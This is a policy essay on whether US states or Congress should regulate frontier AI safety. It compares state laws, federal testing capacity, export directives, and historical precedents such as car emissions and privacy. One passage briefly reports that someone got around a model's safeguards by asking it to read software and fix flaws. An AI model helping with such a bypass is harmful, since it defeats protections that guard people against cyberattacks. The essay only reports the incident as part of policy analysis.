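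The states could reduce the repetition further without help from Congress. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that they share confidential incident reports through a platform that financial regulators already use. All three laws also let a developer meet certain state duties by complying with a future federal standard that is at least roughly equivalent (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026). In California this option covers incident reporting. The Illinois Senate text accepts only a federal standard that also includes independent audits.

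### What compliance costs

The cost of a patchwork is the difference between what a developer spends on obeying all three laws and what it would spend on obeying one federal law of similar strictness. That difference is smaller than the total cost of compliance, because a developer would pay most of the total under a federal law too.

Most of the figures in the debate come from subjects other than frontier safety. Perault and Ramaswamy cite a study of Europe's privacy law in which small companies' profits fell by 12 percent and large companies' by less than 5 percent. They also cite a legislative estimate that AB 1018, a California bill on automated decisions, could cost local government agencies hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Jones writes that inconsistent state laws can raise compliance costs, but gives no amount.

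There is some reason to expect the extra cost to frontier developers to be modest. California's legislature found, in the opening section of SB 53, that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The remaining costs are mostly the Illinois audit, the filing fees and the time of lawyers who track three statutes. The audit may be expensive because few people are qualified to do one, but that expense would come from the stricter rule, and a federal audit requirement would have the same effect.

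Perault and Ramaswamy worry mainly about startups, which often have no general counsel. Their criticism was fair for some bills in 2025, but it applies much less to the final laws, whose main duties begin at $500 million in revenue.

### Where the conflict is greater

Laws on the everyday use of AI are a better example of a patchwork. Colorado's SB 205, which the governor signed in 2024, deals with "algorithmic discrimination", such as when software that screens job applicants treats some groups worse than others. It puts duties on the companies that develop such systems and the businesses that use them. The governor wanted it substantially changed, and by September 2025 the legislature had postponed its start date.

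Laws like this reach far more companies than the frontier laws do, including employers and banks that have never trained a model. States also disagree about what counts as discrimination. Colorado's 2024 law covered unequal results as well as unequal treatment. Texas's 2025 law forbids AI systems intended to discriminate, and unequal results alone don't prove that intent. A hiring company could probably satisfy both states by following the stricter law, but it would need to work out separately which of its tools each law covers and what records to keep. Dozens of such laws could become a serious burden, so the patchwork argument is stronger here than for the frontier safety laws.

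### Will the frontier laws stay alike?

OpenAI acknowledged in 2026 that the state frontier laws share common requirements, though it still warns of a patchwork. In June it published a blueprint for federal legislation based on what it calls reverse federalism, in which large states pass matching laws and Congress later adopts them nationally. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), the blueprint would write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then preempt the states. That plan makes sense only if the three laws are compatible. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft from the same month, also closely follows the laws' shared framework.

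OpenAI replies that the next laws may diverge even if the first three did not. This concern is reasonable, and a later proposal in California supports it. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom proposed giving the state emergency power to shut down AI systems. His plan also included baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). Only months earlier, CSIS had concluded that compulsory shutdown had lost support, because none of the newer state bills it examined included it.

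The California proposals are not law. Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, points out that new state laws usually take effect the following January, and that they would need a two-thirds vote or some other special procedure to take effect sooner. But if California sets its own safety standards, developers could no longer rely on every state accepting whatever framework they write.

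A Massachusetts bill uses the same thresholds as California, while a Michigan bill would cover models that cost as little as $5 million to train if the developer had spent $100 million on models over the past year. The shared definitions may also change. SB 53 requires California's technology department to recommend updates every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but New York and Illinois don't have to adopt them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al. 2026, Carnegie Endowment) adds that California still has to decide how detailed a safety framework must be, and the three states' attorneys general could interpret the same wording differently.

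So far, however, state laws have become more alike. To match California's law, New York rewrote one it had already passed, and CSIS found that key state lawmakers had coordinated their bills. The prediction that state laws would diverge was wrong about the first three, so it needs more evidence than the number of pending bills. Newsom's plan is the best evidence yet for divergence, but even a strict California standard would conflict with another state's law only if that state required something incompatible. Developers would more likely follow California's standard everywhere.

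### When one state sets the rule for everyone

Some critics object to that outcome. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute predicted in Reason's *California's Tech Regulations Could Strangle AI Innovation for the Whole Country* that any comprehensive AI law passed in California would probably become "the de facto national standard". Many AI companies have their headquarters there, and few could ignore such a large market. The GW Regulatory Studies Center expects the three frontier laws together to have a similar effect, because many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever they are.

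The complaint that one state sets policy for the whole country differs from the complaint about a patchwork of state laws, and the two are in tension. If developers follow California's rule nationwide, they have one rule instead of fifty, but people in Ohio live with a policy made by legislators they can't vote for. This democratic objection is stronger against a cap on AI research than against SB 53, which mostly makes developers publish and report information, because filing a safety report in California doesn't change the product that a customer in Ohio receives.

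The argument also has a constitutional version. The Constitution's Commerce Clause gives Congress the power to regulate trade among the states. Courts have inferred from it a limit on state laws, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, that applies even when Congress has passed nothing. Perault and Ramaswamy divide this limit into three rules: a state may not discriminate against businesses from other states, impose burdens on interstate trade that clearly exceed the local benefits, or regulate conduct wholly outside its borders. They accept that few AI bills break the first rule and base their argument on the other two.

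In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the leading recent case, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cruelly small spaces, wherever the farm was. Producers had argued that the state was in effect regulating farms across the country. All nine justices refused to treat a state law as invalid just because it has practical effects elsewhere. They divided over whether the burden was too great. Five voted to end the case, and four would have let the producers continue it. The producers could change all their farms, keep a separate supply for California or stop selling there, and higher costs alone were not enough to defeat the law.

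Perault and Ramaswamy respond that AI developers have fewer choices than pig farmers. A company that releases an open model can't keep others from using it in New York, and a startup can't easily build a separate product for one state. They add that the RAISE Act could make a Seattle company publish safety policies written and carried out in Seattle. They note that six of the nine justices wanted to keep the test that weighs a law's burdens against its benefits, and that a federal appeals court struck down a Minnesota drug-pricing law in 2025 for controlling sales outside the state.

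The developers' strongest argument is that they can't easily offer a different model in each state. But this matters most when a law requires changes to the model itself, and the three frontier laws mainly require documents. California also applies SB 53 to its own companies, including several of the leading developers, so the law is hard to describe as protecting them from out-of-state competitors. After *Ross*, a Commerce Clause challenge to these laws looks difficult. A state cap on self-improvement would be easier to challenge, especially if it covered research done in other states. President Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to CSIS.

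The dormant Commerce Clause argument doesn't depend on how many states have legislated or whether their laws agree, as the patchwork argument does. It is also an answer to Wiener's point that Congress had failed to act, because the clause limits the states even when Congress hasn't legislated. But a court that struck down SB 53 on this ground could not write a federal law to replace it.

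## Is Washington better placed to regulate frontier AI?

State frontier laws have so far been more compatible than Kwon predicted. But in 2024 he gave more space to the argument that federal agencies understand national security risks better than any state does. That argument would apply even if all fifty states passed identical laws. Some people outside AI companies also believe it, and one of them has argued it more carefully than Kwon did.

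### The case for federal capacity

*Congress Should Do Something* (Charlie Bullock, 2026) sets out the case in five steps. Bullock is a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, and opposes broad preemption of state AI laws, so he isn't simply repeating the industry's position.

1. AI could have extremely serious effects on national security within ten years, and possibly within two.
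2. If it does, the country may need serious regulation.
3. The federal government will almost certainly have to do that work. It has far more expertise and money than any state, and it is the only body that people can realistically trust with complex, high-stakes national security projects.
4. An agency can't build the necessary expertise in days or even months.
5. Washington should therefore start building it as soon as possible.

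The first two steps are only that AI might become dangerous enough to need serious rules, and many people who disagree about how likely that is could accept them. The fourth makes the matter urgent, because a government that waits for an emergency will have to improvise.

Bullock's best example is the yearly audit that Illinois will require from 2028. The state's law, SB 315, requires auditors to follow generally accepted standards and to have demonstrated competence, but it gives no agency explicit power to define either. Each AI company also pays its own auditor. He expects auditors to compete by being lenient, with little except the risk of a later lawsuit to discourage a company from hiring one that approves everything. A federal agency with the right powers could license auditors, revoke the licenses of bad ones and write rules on conflicts of interest. He thinks the problem is that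 Illinois lacks the staff and experience to run a complicated program for companies based elsewhere, not that its law was badly drafted.

Illinois could fix part of this by amending its law. New York's law already gives some rulemaking power to the state's Department of Financial Services, which has long supervised banks and insurers. But Bullock doubts, for practical and constitutional reasons, that a state financial regulator could oversee California software companies as rigorously as the US Commerce Department could.

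Washington also has advantages that a state couldn't acquire by hiring more people. Testing whether a model can break into military networks, for example, may require classified information. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (July 15, 2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, warned against states managing significant national security risks, or in effect making national security decisions for the whole country. He wanted to leave highly technical reviews to federal experts with access to classified systems.

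Lehane also wanted a consistent testing process so that the most capable models would quickly reach government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and allied countries, which could use them to defend against attackers. A state that held up a release could unknowingly delay that help. He added that national legislation would give the United States a stronger basis for leading an international framework.

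### What states can do in the meantime

These are good reasons to pass a federal law. But opposing a state law in the meantime also requires arguing that it would obstruct federal work or do more harm than good until Congress acts. Bullock doesn't argue this, and he calls the three state laws an important foundation. He would accept one-to-one preemption, in which a new federal law displaces only state laws on the subjects it regulates, as a reasonable concession in exchange for robust federal rules.

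The three laws require fairly little of state officials because developers write their own safety frameworks. Officials mainly receive reports and can sue a company that breaks the rules. A court deciding whether a company reported an incident within 72 hours needs dates and documents, but probably no secret intelligence. State attorneys general bring similar cases against businesses in other industries.

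States can also protect whistleblowers, since they already regulate employment, and federal lawmakers may have something to learn from them. Bullock criticizes the Great American AI Act, the House discussion draft of June 2026, for protecting only employees who report violations of federal law. California and other states already protect employees who do so. He thinks the bill should also cover someone who reports a serious danger when no law has been broken.

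States are weakest at judging whether a company's safety work is any good. Bullock points to xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which complies with California's SB 53 by publishing a safety framework that he describes as cursory and general. He sees no realistic way for California to make xAI provide as much detail as its competitors usually do. California can penalize a developer for violating its own framework, but this does little to constrain a developer whose framework contains few commitments. A federal agency with the power to set minimum standards for these frameworks could require more.

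Lehane's warning therefore has little force against SB 53, which doesn't ask California to run technical reviews or decide whether a model is safe to release. It has more force against the emergency shutdown power that Newsom proposed in November 2026, because a governor would have to judge how dangerous a model is, perhaps without seeing the classified evidence.

State laws could still hinder federal regulation indirectly. Kwon worried about competition for scarce experts, though a state needs few of them to receive reports. State laws might also delay a better federal law. Bullock reports a common view that federal transparency and audit rules would add little because three states already have similar ones. He thinks this is mistaken, but Congress might be less inclined to act if enough legislators believe it.

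State laws have also influenced Congress, and the House draft follows them closely. CSIS regards the states as test beds for AI policy and thinks Congress should use what they learn instead of treating their laws as an obstacle. SB 53 also did not stop federal agencies from doing more about frontier models in 2026 than they had before.

### CAISI's work and resources

Federal agencies did all this without a new statute. CAISI, the Commerce Department center that tests frontier models, had the most direct role. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI had made similar agreements in 2024, and Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the center had renegotiated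 both.

CAISI can therefore examine models from five large developers before the public can use them. This federal capacity is real, but it depends on the companies' consent. In NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center describes its work in terms of voluntary agreements, voluntary standards and unclassified evaluations. (The administration gave the center this longer name in 2026.) Other agencies are mostly responsible for the classified testing that Lehane had in mind.

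CAISI is also very small. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). In May the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, put CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and still thought this too little for the work the administration had given it. The same Associated Press report said that OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the center more money and support, which fits the company's stated preference for federal oversight.

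The center has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired and fired one director within days in April. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The head of NIST, the center's parent agency, has since filled in.

In June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results (*CAISI Letter*, 2026). By November it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News. The administration also planned to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House, and a White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department (Reuters, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). Critics fear that politics will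 now influence the center's findings, while others hope that being closer to the president will bring it more money and attention.

Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that Congress should establish the center in law, which would help protect it from political pressure and make it harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

### The June order and the export controls

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself, and restricted access to it. The White House briefly considered requiring government review before companies released such models. On June 2, President Trump instead signed an order for voluntary review.

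The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs federal agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects secret government networks, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and may work with the government to choose those partners. This part of the order explicitly does not authorize a mandatory license or permit for releasing AI models.

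A writer in Just Security, an online journal of national security law, pointed out that Trump had cited no statute that would let him require such permits, and argued that without one he could not lawfully have made the review compulsory. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order could be the basis of a workable system but criticized it for leaving participation voluntary.

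Ten days later, on June 12, the government used a different power when the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control directive. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a related model already released to the public. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Transformer reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on reopening the models. Anthropic restored access on July 1.

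In one evening, the federal government took away a model that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. No state could have acted on that scale. It is less clear that the government acted with superior expertise. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, essentially by asking the model to read some software and fix its flaws. It said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a workaround. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, and Bullock leaves open whether the decision was wise.

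He argues that even if the order was justified, the government seems to have been taken by surprise. It improvised with powers not designed for AI and gave the company no due process. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, told Politico that there had been "no preparatory work, no hiring of experts", as PYMNTS reported. Khan's account supports Bullock's claim that capacity takes time to build. But it suggests that in June 2026 the government was still some way from having the capacity that Kwon had told California to rely on in 2024.

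Export controls are also poorly suited to dealing with unsafe models. The directive concerned access by foreigners, and Anthropic shut out Americans only to be sure of complying. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised developers to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A company that could reliably check nationality could obey a similar order and still serve Americans, including any who wanted to use the model for hacking. A law written for unsafe models could let the government stop access for everyone.

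Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

### Voluntary review in practice

OpenAI had a milder experience two weeks later. On June 26 it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, and Altman publicly called this bad news. The administration approved a broad release by July 8. The Center for American Progress argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that these events amounted to licensing without explicit authority from Congress, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. The center is a liberal think tank that often opposes Trump, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation reached much the same conclusion in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

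The liberal center also calls the June 12 directive a stark contradiction of the June 2 order, though technically it wasn't. The order stated only that its own provisions did not authorize licensing, and the Commerce Department relied on export control law instead. Still, that distinction would do little to reassure a developer deciding whether to refuse a "voluntary" request.

The administration finished its framework for voluntary review in early August. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, described it as a set of tests of hacking ability, so it apparently leaves out the biological and chemical risks that Kwon had also wanted federal agencies to manage. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, which their developers don't let others download, and doesn't clearly define the "state-of-the-art" capabilities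 that bring a model under review.

The White House has not published the framework, so a California legislator deciding whether to defer to federal review can't read the rules for that review. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for information about the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The two sides reached an agreement in September, but in early November the administration declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists several things that outsiders still don't know, including who has seen the framework and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

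## When does waiting for a federal law mean having no law?

By early December 2026, federal agencies were testing frontier models by agreement with their developers, but Congress had passed no law that put safety duties on those developers. Critics cite this gap against the developers' reply that they wanted federal rules, but often conflate three charges. The first is that the companies contradicted themselves by asking for regulation and then opposing it. The second is that they were insincere when they asked for federal rules and only wanted to stop state ones. The third is that, whatever the companies meant, their position left them with no binding rules to follow.

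A company can be guilty of one of these and not the others. An executive who has always asked for a federal law, and truly wants one, may still help leave the public without any law for ten years. A company that seeks a federal law only to escape a stricter state law may help create a federal law that binds it, roughly as American car makers did in the 1960s.

### Evidence for each charge

Four kinds of evidence bear on these charges, and each tells us more about some than about others.

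| Evidence | Contradiction | Insincerity | No binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the requested federal rules be binding? | Matters if the company later opposes duties it once asked for | Requests that get vaguer as a law gets closer look bad | Only binding rules can replace what a state law would have required |
| Does the company want federal law first, or preemption first? | Little bearing | Wanting preemption now and rules later looks bad | Preemption first can leave a gap |
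| Does it accept state law in the meantime? | Matters only if it had earlier accepted or rejected state rules | Acceptance is a sign of good faith | Acceptance helps to fill the gap |
| How does it respond to actual federal bills? | Matters if a bill matches its earlier request | The best test | Matters if its support or opposition changes the outcome |

Contradiction is the narrowest charge, because a critic has to show that two of a company's positions are incompatible. OpenAI had not promised in 2023 to accept state laws, so its opposition to SB 1047 did not contradict what it had said about which level of government should act. OpenAI would have more trouble explaining opposition to a federal bill containing the licenses or tests that Altman had described to the Senate.

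Insincerity is harder to prove, because outsiders can't see motives and most companies have several at once. It's easy to say you want a federal law, so the best evidence is what a company does when Congress considers a bill that imposes real duties. Opposing one such bill proves little, because a company can want a federal law and reasonably think a particular draft is bad. If it opposes every binding draft for years, with a new reason each time, its sincerity is much harder to defend.

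Critics can charge that waiting for a federal law means, in effect, having no law. Whether they are right depends on how likely Congress is to act and on what a state law would have done until then, not on the developers' motives. The charge is also against the position rather than any one letter. OpenAI may have had little influence on Newsom, who gave other reasons for his veto.

### What waiting costs

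Suppose, as an illustration and not a forecast, that Congress has a 15 percent chance of passing a frontier safety law at the end of each year. The chance of having no federal law is then 100 percent during the first year, 85 percent during the second, 72 percent during the third, 61 percent during the fourth and 52 percent during the fifth. These add up to an average of about 3.7 years without a federal law out of five. After five years, there is a 44 percent chance that Congress still hasn't acted.

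If Congress instead has a 50 percent chance of passing a law each year, the average wait falls to about 1.9 years, and the chance of having no federal law at the end of the period falls to 3 percent.

A state law could cover those years, and Congress could preempt it on the day a federal law took effect. Until then, the choice is between the state law and no law. A developer who opposes a state law that would lapse in this way gives up whatever good it would do during the wait, which at 15 percent lasts most of the five years.

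Wanting federal rules can still be a good reason for developers to oppose a state law, but only if the state law would do more harm than good while it was in force, or would delay or weaken the eventual federal law.

### Would the state law do more harm than good?

Critics of SB 1047 made serious arguments that it would do harm. Lofgren feared that developers would stop releasing open models, and Newsom thought the bill could give the public a false sense of security. But a federal law with the same text would have had the same faults, so these arguments don't support leaving regulation to Congress. They are reasons to amend the bill, as Anthropic proposed, or to reject it at any level of government.

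The reply holds only if a state law would cause harms that a federal law would not. Kwon predicted a patchwork of laws, competition for scarce experts and companies leaving California, but gave little evidence for any of these. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener said earlier warnings that companies would leave over the state's data privacy law had proved false.

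How much the public loses by waiting also depends on how dangerous frontier models are before Congress acts. Altman's wish to reserve licensing for much more capable systems gives some support to the view that the danger would be small. But less than two years after Kwon's letter, Anthropic was restricting access to Mythos.

California's wait was fairly short. If Newsom had signed the bill he vetoed in September 2024, it would normally have taken effect the following January. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so the veto left the state without a frontier AI law for about a year. California ended that wait by passing SB 53 itself, without a law from Congress.

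### Would it make federal law later or weaker?

A state law might reduce the pressure on Congress, as Bullock's account suggested. Members of Congress from a state with a strong law may also refuse to replace it with a weaker federal one.

This supports the reply only if the delay is large compared with the good that the state law does. Suppose a state law halves the yearly chance of a federal law, from 15 percent to 7.5 percent. Over a five-year period, the average time without a federal law grows from 3.7 years to 4.3. The public loses about seven months of federal law but gains more than four years of state law. The public would be better off with the state law if each year of it did more than about a seventh as much good as a year of the federal law.

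The reply is stronger if Congress was likely to act anyway. If the state law cut the yearly chance of a federal law from 50 percent to 25 percent, the state law would have to be more than a third as good as the federal one. The reply is also stronger over a longer period. Suppose a state law eliminated a 15 percent yearly chance of a federal one. To make up for this, the state law would need to be about a quarter as good as the federal law over five years, and about two-thirds as good over twenty. A developer could therefore reasonably object to a weak state law that was likely to block a strong federal one for decades, but would need some evidence that the state law would have that effect.

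### Why state laws may speed Congress up

Several legal scholars have argued that state laws tend to make federal laws more likely. In 1985, Elliott, Ackerman and Millian observed that inconsistent state rules could lead an industry to lobby for uniform federal ones. They thought the first important federal air pollution laws came about partly because the car and soft coal industries faced state laws that were getting stricter and might differ from one another.

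An industry that would rather have no regulation may prefer one federal law to many state laws, especially if the federal law sets a ceiling that states cannot exceed. DeShazo and Freeman (2007), in *Timing and Form of Federal Regulation*, named this idea "defensive preemption theory". They added that state laws can also lead supporters of regulation to seek a federal law. On climate change, for example, state measures were too limited to satisfy environmentalists. Both sides then want Congress to act, but they want different laws.

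Hills (2007), in *Against Preemption*, relied on a similar mechanism to argue that courts should be slow to find that a federal law preempts state law. He argued that Congress tends to avoid divisive subjects and concentrate on services for constituents, but that a state that regulates a business gives that business a reason to put the subject on Congress's agenda. Hills thought the burden of getting Congress to act should fall on business groups because they have steadier incentives to seek preemption than their opponents have to resist it. The opponents also tend to rely on publicity, which makes the debate in Congress more visible.

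By his argument, even a clumsy state law might do some good by making Congress decide. If he is right, a developer who wants a federal law should expect state laws to bring it closer. Stopping them, including through a moratorium like the one the Senate rejected in 2025, would then remove a reason for Congress to act.

### How car makers came to accept federal rules

The history of car emissions fits the theory well. In 1953, Kenneth Hahn, a member of Los Angeles County's governing board, began writing to the heads of the big car companies to ask them to control exhaust fumes voluntarily. After twelve years of letters, Hahn (1965) told President Lyndon Johnson that every major company had refused and that Congress had to make the controls mandatory.

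California had already acted without waiting for a federal law. In 1960 it set up a board that could require smog controls on new cars, according to EBSCO's *Congress Passes the Motor Vehicle Air Pollution Control Act*. California was the largest single-state market for new cars, and manufacturers promised to have exhaust controls ready by the 1967 model year. By 1964, they had concluded that federal legislation was inevitable. They offered to drop their opposition to exhaust standards in return for two years' notice and uniform national rules.

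Congress passed the act in October 1965. The next year, the health department issued the first federal standards, which applied to 1968 models and were similar to California's. State law had also helped show that federal law was practical. James Quigley, an assistant secretary at the department, told Hahn that the industry's plans to comply with California's rules showed the technology existed to reduce emissions nationally.

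By 1967, several other states were preparing to follow California in setting their own standards, and manufacturers told Congress they needed a single national standard, as the National Research Council's *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions* (2006) recounts. Congress then barred states from setting emission standards for new cars but let California apply for a waiver. The car makers had wanted Congress to bar California's standards too. Representative John Dingell of Michigan proposed an amendment to do this, and a House committee removed the waiver, but the full House restored it by a large margin, according to Stanford's *California's vehicle emissions fight continues a 50-year struggle*. California had received more than 100 waivers by 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *California and the Clean Air Act (CAA) Waiver* (2025) found.

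The car makers' support for federal rules does not seem sincere, since they accepted them only when they expected to get them anyway. But drivers across the country got binding standards, and preemption never left a state without any, because federal standards existed before Congress displaced the state ones.

For ten years, this arrangement barred the other states from requiring cleaner cars than the federal standard did, even where their air was bad. In 1977 a House committee concluded that preemption was preventing "effective protection of public health", according to the National Research Council, and Congress let other states adopt standards identical to California's. This gave manufacturers two sets of rules to meet, and in 1990 Congress made explicit that no state could force them to build a "third vehicle". A frontier AI law could follow the same design, with one federal standard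 and one stricter state standard that other states may copy.

### Where the theory fails

DeShazo and Freeman, writing about climate change, expected Congress to pass a law fairly soon, probably with a cap-and-trade system, in which companies buy and sell a limited number of permits to pollute. Congress didn't pass one; the most successful bill passed the House 219 to 212 in 2009 but failed in the Senate.

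Johnston (2014), in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization*, argued that the costs of a national limit on carbon were too uneven. In 2002, Wyoming and West Virginia got well over 95 percent of their electricity from coal, and another eighteen states got more than half. Nine states got less than a quarter. A limit would have raised costs for industry in the states that burned coal and given the others an advantage, and the likely losers were in the majority. Johnston also thought older industrial states had supported the national air pollution standards of the 1970s partly to stop cleaner, less developed states from attracting their factories, which is a different explanation from defensive preemption.

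Defensive preemption can explain why an industry asks for a federal law, but Congress may still refuse to pass one. The obstacle Johnston describes looks smaller for frontier AI, because safety duties would burden a handful of companies rather than electricity customers in every state. But that concentration also means few states have a local industry that would gain from such a law, so fewer members of Congress have an economic reason to push for it.

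Congress may also respond to conflicting state laws by removing legal duties. Alvarez (2025), in *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*, argues that legal conflict makes Congress act. In her example from the 1990s, courts disagreed about whether websites were liable for what their users posted, and Congress responded with Section 230, which largely protects websites from that liability. The example supports her point about when Congress acts, but it weakens the hope that state AI laws will lead to strong federal ones.

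Hills's theory also depends on state laws imposing costs that companies dislike enough to go to Congress. Law & Liberty's *Immigration and Preemption* complains that when states and the federal government share power over a subject, companies end up under the rules of the strictest regulator. But the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois are compatible and fairly cheap to obey, so they may give developers less reason to seek a federal law than conflicting car standards would have given carmakers. Closer coordination among the states weakens this pressure further, though it also reduces the need for a federal law to end the patchwork.

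### Data privacy

Privacy is the closest comparison, because it involves the same state, many of the same companies and the same request for a single national law. California passed its privacy law in June 2018. That September, as defensive preemption theory would predict, executives from Google, Amazon, Apple and other companies told a Senate committee that they supported federal privacy legislation, and several wanted it to override state laws.

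Congress then considered bills but passed no comprehensive privacy law. The American Data Privacy and Protection Act came closest. A House committee approved it 53 to 2 in July 2022, with both no votes coming from California Democrats. One was Anna Eshoo, who two years later urged her state to defer to Washington on AI. Pelosi, then speaker, objected that the bill did not guarantee Californians the same protections as their own law, and the House never voted on it. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024 when House committee leaders canceled a vote after Republican leaders objected. Throughout, members also disagreed about whether individuals should be able to sue companies.

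Technology companies complained about the patchwork of state privacy laws, but Alvarez, who writes for the Center for American Progress, argues that they helped to preserve it. She says companies were often the first to oppose comprehensive federal privacy bills, including ones that would have preempted state laws. Companies have a partial defense, since the 2022 and 2024 bills would have preempted only some state laws. A company could want a federal privacy law and still think these bills would not give it one set of rules. But if companies would accept only a bill that displaced every state protection, they made a federal law much harder to pass.

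In June 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on another attempt, the Republican-backed SECURE Data Act. It would replace 22 state privacy laws, according to IANS's *US Privacy Bill Clash Over AI and Data Protection* (2026), and critics objected that it was weaker than some of them, including California's. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reported that supporters presented it as a sensible extension of the state laws, while opponents thought it favored companies over consumers. A narrower bill on children's internet safety made more progress that month. House members from both parties agreed to add privacy and data broker provisions, with revisions meant to meet Democrats' concerns about state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026). Captain Compliance's *Federal privacy legislation in 2026*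 (2026), whose publisher sells compliance software, counted 49 federal privacy bills by September, but Congress had still not passed a comprehensive one.

Congress has not passed a privacy law in the more than eight years since California did. If it had had a 50 percent chance of passing one each year, the probability of eight failures in a row would have been about 0.4 percent. With a 15 percent chance each year, that probability would have been about 27 percent, so the lower figure fits the record much better.

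Privacy legislation is also the best evidence for the developers' side that a state law can delay a federal one, since California's members of Congress resisted the 2022 federal bill to protect their state's law. But the Federal Trade Commission had recommended online privacy legislation in 2000, and Congress passed no comprehensive law in the eighteen years before California passed its own. Californians have had enforceable privacy rights since 2020, and would have had none of them if their legislature had waited for Congress.

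Congress might move faster on frontier AI than it has on privacy. A privacy law affects almost every business that keeps customer records, while a frontier safety law affects a few developers, and the national security risks give both parties a reason to act. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* that the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state laws for three years, had sponsors from both parties. The bill came after California and New York had passed their frontier laws, as Hills would expect. It also came two months after Anthropic announced Mythos, so the state laws may not have been the only cause.

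## What did developers ask Washington for in 2025?

The charge that developers wanted federal action without federal obligations for themselves rests mainly on what they did in 2025. Over the previous two years, Congress had considered 158 bills that mentioned AI but passed no comprehensive AI law, according to a Brennan Center count cited in Marketplace's *The case for a comprehensive federal law to oversee AI* (2025). In February, President Trump's science office asked the public what a new AI Action Plan should contain. It had received more than 8,700 comments by March 18, including filings from most of the leading developers, according to IAPP's *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan*.

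The companies knew what the Trump administration wanted to hear. Vice President JD Vance had just told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* concluded from the companies' filings that they had heeded his warning. But a company can adopt the administration's tone and still ask for a binding rule, so the requests themselves are better evidence of what the companies wanted.

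### OpenAI's proposed trade

OpenAI's filing of March 13, signed by Lehane (2025), begins its detailed proposals with preemption. Under this proposal, AI companies would work with the federal government "on a purely voluntary and optional basis", sharing what they learned and giving officials access to their models where appropriate. In exchange, they would get "relief from the 781 and counting proposed AI-related bills" that states had introduced that year.

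The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a redesigned AI Safety Institute. Federal agencies would test models on secure premises, compare them with foreign ones, coordinate technical standards and pass on classified warnings about threats. Companies that joined would get an easier path to government contracts and "liability protections including preemption from state-based regulations that focus on frontier model security". Lehane gave SB 1047 as an example of such a regulation.

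One description of what companies would get is broader than the other. The 781 bills covered subjects that Kwon's 2024 letter had left to the states, such as deepfakes and bias in hiring, while the promise of preemption covers only frontier safety, which Kwon had wanted to reserve for Washington. If OpenAI meant the narrower one, it was asking for the same split between state and federal rules as before. But the filing doesn't repeat Kwon's concession that states could regulate other subjects, and it also asks the government to guarantee that state laws don't undermine the country's lead in AI, a request that could apply to almost any state AI law.

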